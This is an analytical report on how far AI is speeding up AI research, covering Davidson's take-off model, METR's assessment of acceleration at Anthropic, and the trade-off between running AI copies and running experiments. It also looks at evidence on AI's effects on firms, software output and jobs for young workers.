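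Anthropic already uses many copies of its models for AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as they used to. The agents can't yet do the whole job, and even if they could, progress would not increase in proportion to the number of researchers.

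### Davidson's model of take-off

Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, mainly measures take-off by how many years pass between two milestones. AI reaches the first when it could "readily automate" a fifth of all cognitive tasks, and the second when it could do the same for every one of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does during physical work, such as a plumber deciding which pipe to cut. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

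"Readily" means that an organisation could profitably put the AI to work within a year if it made this a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The definition therefore depends on the number of copies as well as on what each can do, so an AI that could do half of all cognitive tasks but ran as a single copy would not count as automating half of them.

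Take-off happens through a feedback loop:

1. AI does some of the tasks involved in designing chips, writing training software and producing everything else.
2. Chips and training methods improve faster, so the same money trains a more capable model.
3. AI's success attracts investment, so developers also have more money to spend on training.
4. The next model can do more tasks, including more of the research, and the loop repeats.

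The loop is weak when AI can do 20% of the tasks, because people still have to do the other 80%. It gets much stronger as AI comes close to doing all of them, for the same reason that the last tasks matter most to output. Davidson's central estimate for the whole take-off was about three years.

He distinguishes this from an "impact take-off", which he measures by the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Regulation could delay AI's effects for decades after it learns to do every task. A limited supply of physical equipment would also hold back output. In his model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay the same.

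Davidson mostly ignores the cost of running AI because he thought hardware that could match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour. He acknowledges that AI might be very expensive to run when it first learns a task. In that case, researchers could have a system that did every task but too few copies of it to speed up their work.

### Scenarios with hundreds of thousands of copies

The best-known numbers come from *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month account that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In it, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research.

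| Date in the scenario | Copies | Speed compared with people | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000, worth 50,000 of the best human coders | 30 times | 4 times normal |
| September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50 times | About 50 times normal |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 1.5 million top programmers in March, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. They attribute this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to extra programming. By September, the copies are equivalent to about ten times as many people, and progress has sped up by an even larger factor because the new model is also much better at research. OpenBrain still doesn't have enough computing power for all the experiments its copies would otherwise run.

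In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described millions of AI instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in 2025 that it expected such AI by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei predicted that it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That would be a tenfold speed-up from a workforce equal to at least ten million extremely clever people.

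Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes the more modest forecast that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. Anthropic's 30,000 agents fit the middle of that range if each one counts as a member of staff, which is a generous assumption.

None of these figures is a measurement. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave theirs in a fictional scenario, and Amodei was describing a system that didn't exist. But both expected progress to speed up by far less than the workforce grew.

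### A thousand times as many researchers

In June 2026 Anthropic described a possible future in which 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organisations, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. That would be a thousandfold increase in workers per company. To estimate how much faster research would go, economists often use a formula from the study of innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. The computation needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a basic measure of performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With constant exponents, the formula is:

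growth rate of efficiency ∝ *L*^λ / *A*^β

*L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the efficiency they have already achieved. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because some of them do the same work as others. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, since identical training tends to give them similar ideas, though they can share results quickly. If β is above 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

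The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. This gives only the ratio, so suppose for illustration that both exponents are 0.5. Suppose also that a laboratory suddenly has 1,000 times as many researchers, and enough chips for all their experiments.

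Progress is about 32 times faster at first, then slows as the easy improvements run out. After about 1.8 years, efficiency has risen 1,000-fold and is back to tripling every year. The same improvement would have taken 6.3 years at the old pace, which relied on research effort tripling every year. The thousandfold workforce has therefore saved the laboratory about four and a half years. After that, progress keeps slowing unless research effort grows again.

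That would be a dramatic couple of years, but the acceleration would still be far less than a thousandfold. The least realistic part of the scenario is the assumption that there are enough chips for everyone's experiments.

### Dividing chips between copies and experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, often small ones, and seeing whether the ideas improve them. Experiments accounted for about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The final training runs of released models took the other 10%. Chips that are running digital researchers can't be used for these experiments.

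Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips, which it uses only for experiments. It then gets an AI that can do everything its researchers do. Each chip can run 6.4 digital researchers, the rate used in the earlier estimate of 115 million digital workers worldwide. The table shows total research effort relative to the starting level, assuming researchers and experiments matter equally. All the figures are new calculations.

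| Chips running copies | Digital researchers | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 6,400 | 2.7 | 1.75 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 7.6 | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 320,000 | 12.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 576,000 | 7.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The elasticity here measures how easily extra thinking makes up for missing experiments. If it is 1, the laboratory does best with about 320,000 digital researchers. If it is 0.5, the best number is about 23,000, and even that many raise research effort by a factor of only 1.85. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and the original staff already used all the computing power available, running even one digital researcher uses chips without increasing research effort.

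Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, which would be expensive. Using AI in place of the extra researchers would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

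OpenAI seems to think it needs many more copies. In July 2026 it announced that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth doesn't show that the elasticity is high, because the first copies can be very useful even at an elasticity of 0.5. Going from 0.01% to 1% of the chips in the table would also be a 100-fold increase.

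Better AI might need fewer chips, because a clever researcher can often learn as much from a small experiment as a careless one can from a large one. But some ideas work only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates appear in the same paper, found that improvements to the first stage of training raised efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. A million digital researchers with only enough chips for small experiments might keep finding improvements that made little difference to the best models.

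Another possible explanation for that pattern is that developers found methods that suit large models because they knew they would soon have more chips. If their chip supply had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that worked better on the chips they had.

### How much faster Anthropic is going

Anthropic rates its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it at AL5.

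Leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily mean producing a quarter of the progress. A study Anthropic published in October of its own staff found that agents under employees' direct control worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But the agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. On some teams, reading everything the agents produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The iXBT article also notes that the hours measure how long agents ran and are not evidence of how useful their work was.

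The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on staff, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

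METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, AI mostly helped people do research and wasn't yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

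The 1.9 figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the change look bigger. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

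Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it included newer, unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the new findings meant Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

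Speed-ups look much larger when the measure is closer to an individual's work:

| Measure at Anthropic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Employees' own estimate with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Code merged per person per day, by mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity of individual researchers, inferred from the code | Over 2 times |
| Benchmark progress | 1.9 times |
| Benchmark progress, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

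Thomas Kwa of METR made the inference from code, and it covers only the effect of coding agents. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. People answered without much effort, and a company doesn't become 12 times faster just because each employee does. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the same experiments to finish.

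In its May review of a February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample in Anthropic's surveys and the way Anthropic had asked the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. The November findings suggest that this has now happened, even though the models still need people to supervise them.

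### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Faster progress doesn't prove that the feedback loop can run by itself, because Anthropic also kept adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps speeding up even if staff numbers and computing power stay fixed. Even a fully automated laboratory would slow down if ideas got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

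Their condition depends on three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is about 1. The third number is about 6.5, which means a model gains one ECI point when its algorithms become roughly 15% more efficient. But that improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so the better model must raise research effort by about 15% to keep the pace from falling, and by more than that to increase it.

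Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic's engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' labour is only part of research.

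But the return per point is probably rising. Employees' estimates of their own productivity doubled in a few months, from about 6 times with Claude Mythos 5 to about 12 times with the newest internal model. If the doubling were real and research effort rose in proportion, the gain would exceed 15% per point unless the new model was at least five points better. This new calculation shows that Cunningham and colleagues' result from September could change quickly, but it relies on polls that METR barely trusts, so it can't establish that the loop has become self-sustaining.

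Two of them emphasised this uncertainty in a note for METR (2026), published in July before METR's researchers had seen Anthropic's data. They called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Likewise, chip software that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely because AI helps most with improvements that a computer can easily check.

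METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, METR wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. METR also found a larger speed-up than forecasters had expected. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and a doubling by October is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

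### From AI research to the rest of the economy

A take-off in AI research might not spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI could therefore keep getting better at programming, mathematics and training AI while improving only slowly at running a hospital or managing a building site, where it takes longer to find out whether a decision was right.

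In their scenarios for the American economy to 2030, Korinek, Jones and colleagues also considered how much AI would raise output by speeding up innovation. They found only small effects by 2030, which they called a likely lower bound. Their scenarios assume in advance how much work AI will be able to do each year. If digital researchers improved AI faster than expected, the economy would move towards a more extreme scenario, and this could matter far more than innovation's direct effect on output.

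*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Korinek with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, models the AI research feedback loop together with economic loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues use this work to show that the loops add up, so growth can accelerate even when no single loop is strong enough by itself. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a combined strength of 1. At 9% per ECI point, the research loop supplies about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

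They would probably act more slowly, since a laboratory can adopt a better algorithm in days but must wait years for a new chip factory. They also need public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

The gap between being able to do AI research and being able to do other jobs might not last long. A major limitation of today's models is that they can't learn a new job from a little experience, as a person does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system used to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that gives models this ability. A few tens of thousands of copies that could only do AI research would then have produced a system that could learn most other jobs, and the developer could start copying that system instead.

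## Checking the estimates against observed effects on firms and jobs

Developers already run AI models in very large numbers, so we can compare the earlier estimates with what has happened. The middle estimate for September 2026 was that AI could replace about 54 million people, or 1.5% of the world's workers. Even if employers used all of this capacity, world output would rise by only 1% or 2%, which is less than a normal year's growth and easy to miss in national statistics. Any effect should be clearer in office work, and clearest in programming, where people adopted AI early.

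### How many firms use AI, and how many profit from it

In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. By July 2026 the share was 22%, but some of the increase comes from the Census Bureau broadening its question in November 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the broader question. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031.

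A firm that uses AI may use it for very little. In April 2026, OpenAI published a study of more than 900 occupations. In those at highest risk of automation, such as data entry and bookkeeping, AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*. But people in those jobs used it for less than a quarter of that share, or at most about 22% of their tasks. An estimate based on what AI can do would therefore overstate its current use in these jobs at least fourfold.

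Large companies have gone further than most with AI agents. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

That result is disappointing if agents are as cheap as the earlier estimates suggest, but profits are an imperfect measure of AI's effect on output. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass most of the saving on to customers. A company also has to pay for the AI and reorganise its work before it saves much. And McKinsey's 37% counts companies with any effect at all, so it would stay the same if those companies' gains went from tiny to large.

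### Writing code and shipping software

Software is a good place to follow AI's effects from a single task to a finished product, because programmers' tools record each stage. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit". When a piece of work is ready, the programmer opens a "pull request" for colleagues to review and merge into the shared code. The team then packages the code into a release for users.

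*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

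Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and it grew with use. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, with weak statistical support, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

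The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, while in older ones the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. Many businesses depend on old code, so their gains could be smaller.

Reviewing this code became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

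The earlier formula for how much labour a digital worker saves assumed that someone checks all of its work. This company saved more labour by checking less. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss faults that take years to surface.

In the same study, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The April spending works out to about $19 per pull request, according to a calculation for this report. If AI raised output 1.46-fold, each additional pull request cost about $61 in tokens, less than the $75 used earlier for an hour of an engineer's pay. The $61 excludes the time people spent directing the agents and reviewing their code.

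He and colleagues had no data on whether customers got more from the company as a result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effects further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same week because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

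The table shows output after adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 in two of them and more mildly in a third. But total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

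The gains shrink because people still do much of the work after the code is written, such as reviewing the changes, fitting them together and deciding when the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which is lower than the 0.5 used in most of the earlier calculations and close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti argued for.

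In the labour-only formula, AI that did half of all tasks could multiply output by at most 2.5 with an elasticity of 0.25, compared with 4 with an elasticity of 0.5. To raise output sixteenfold, as a decade of growth at Cotra's pace would, AI would have to do at least 87.5% of tasks at the lower elasticity, instead of 75%. Unlimited free AI would raise output by 30% at the lower elasticity if it did about 18% of tasks. These are new calculations, and an elasticity measured between the stages of making software may not apply to the whole economy, where customers can also switch from one product to another.

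Counting releases could understate the gain, since each release may now contain more and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. But flat app usage suggests that even 30% might overstate the benefit to users. Either way, an AI that writes 17 times as much code has not made the software industry 17 times as productive.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

If AI is replacing people, payroll records should show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million workers each month up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with, and measures how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

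The study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

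The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with work they still do themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

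A 19% gap is serious for young people looking for work but small for the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. By this report's own calculation, the missing jobs amount to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, even if AI caused the entire gap. This is close to the earlier estimate that AI could replace 1.5% of the world's workers. The match is partly coincidence, because the first figure is a share of American jobs and the second is based on the capacity of the world's chips.

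AI may well have caused only part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive, and they report several weaknesses:

- The gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9, when they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. AI might be replacing the skills that colleges teach, or graduates might be having trouble for some other reason.
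- A large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey and 13 in the payroll data.
- Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They had boomed during the pandemic and then fallen back to their earlier position by late 2022. They have since dropped about 17 points further, which the end of the boom can't explain.

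### The case for blaming remote work

The main rival explanation is that working from home made beginners less attractive to hire. Beginners need supervision and learn a lot from colleagues, and both are harder remotely. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones exposed to AI. If a study looks only at AI, the effects of remote work could therefore appear to be effects of AI.

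Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared AI exposure and remote work as predictors of junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. On its own, high exposure to AI predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. In another test, firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior staff than otherwise similar firms.

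OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports that a New York Fed analysis also linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

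Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that remote work explains little in their data, since accounting for it reduces the gap for young workers only from about 18 points to 15. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect that the two studies disagree because theirs uses payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler's uses online profiles and job advertisements.

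The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that the decline in junior hiring seemed to begin about six months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started it. AI can't have had much effect in 2023 either, when fewer than 4% of firms said they used it. The 19% gap in the payroll data had already reached 15% by July 2025, before the most capable agents arrived. But the gap has kept widening as AI has spread, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025. They say their results don't rule out strong effects from AI.

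Remote work may also have made it easier to use AI for junior office jobs. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic broke these jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. A company that already sends a junior analyst written assignments by message can try sending them to a model.

National unemployment figures give little evidence that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, though those without degrees are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. This is good evidence that the job market is weak in general, but AI could still be making it worse for some graduates.

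OpenAI's April study also found little sign of disruption in unemployment. It put 18% of jobs in the category at highest near-term risk of automation, and said another 24% could shrink, 12% could grow and 46% faced the least immediate change. OpenAI warned that these categories are not forecasts of job losses. So far, unemployment has risen less in the highest-risk category than in the least-change category, Axios reports. OpenAI has a commercial interest in calming fears about jobs.

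Occupations may be the wrong unit for detecting AI's effects. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), another OpenAI study, classified more than 800,000 work-related messages to ChatGPT. Most concerned general work such as writing emails. Of those about a particular occupation's tasks, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a salesperson might use ChatGPT to analyse customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. The firm might then hire fewer analysts, and the reason wouldn't show up in a study of how analysts use AI.

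### Small effects or early ones

Korinek and colleagues write that AI's muted effects on the labour market so far could mean either that the effects will stay modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. It is hard to tell which from 2026 data, because almost all of the difference in wages and employment between their model's modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027.

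The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the effects are small, AI will keep producing far more code than finished software, because people will still do the other work needed to finish it. The employment gap will level off and remain mostly among beginners. More firms will use AI, but the share with higher earnings will hardly change. Economists will find that remote work and the end of the pandemic boom caused much of what they blamed on AI.

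If the effects are still at an early stage, software releases should start to catch up with commits as AI takes over reviewing and testing. Firms that reorganised their work around AI should report higher earnings after a delay, much as computers raised productivity only once companies had changed how they worked. The employment gap should spread to experienced workers, and layoffs should account for more of it.

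Software offers some support for the second view. In Demirer and colleagues' estimates, autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%, and adding agents brought the rise to 30%. Autocomplete seems to help only with writing code, whereas agents also help at later stages. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain approached a doubling only after about nine months of use, so a study of a few weeks would have missed most of it. Both studies' data end by spring 2026 and leave out newer models. The strongest evidence for the first view is that people aren't using new apps more, since better programming agents wouldn't by themselves create more demand.

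Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected, can't be the whole explanation, because AI still fails at many complete jobs when people try it. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures whether a client would accept the result. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is only a baseline. But much newer models also fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own work in November 2026. METR's long time horizons are compatible with both results because METR measured them on tidier tasks.

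### Measures to watch

A few measures would show whether a transformation had begun. The scenarios in the table come from Korinek and colleagues and describe the United States in 2030.

| Measure | Latest value or baseline | Sign of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | About 2% a year, the long-run American average | Several years far above that average; output growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario |
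| Labour's share of American income | 60% | A rapid fall, to 45.2% in the extreme scenario |
| Price of automated work | About $61 in tokens per additional pull request, April 2026 | A falling price for finished work, including the cost of checking it |
| Unsupervised completion of whole jobs | 2.5% of freelance projects, October 2025; none of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 | Most projects, across many occupations |
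| Employment gap in exposed jobs | 19% for ages 22–25, June 2026; no comparable gap for older workers | A similar gap among experienced workers |

Unsupervised completion would probably change first, because researchers can measure it as soon as a model exists. Prices should change next, as businesses work out how much checking the new model needs. Employment takes longer, since firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Productivity and labour's share of income would probably change last. They also move for reasons unrelated to AI, so one good or bad year would be weak evidence.

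A low token price can also be misleading. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months, partly because developers switched to it from another tool. The most useful comparison would be between the full cost of a finished job that a customer accepts and what a person would have charged for it.
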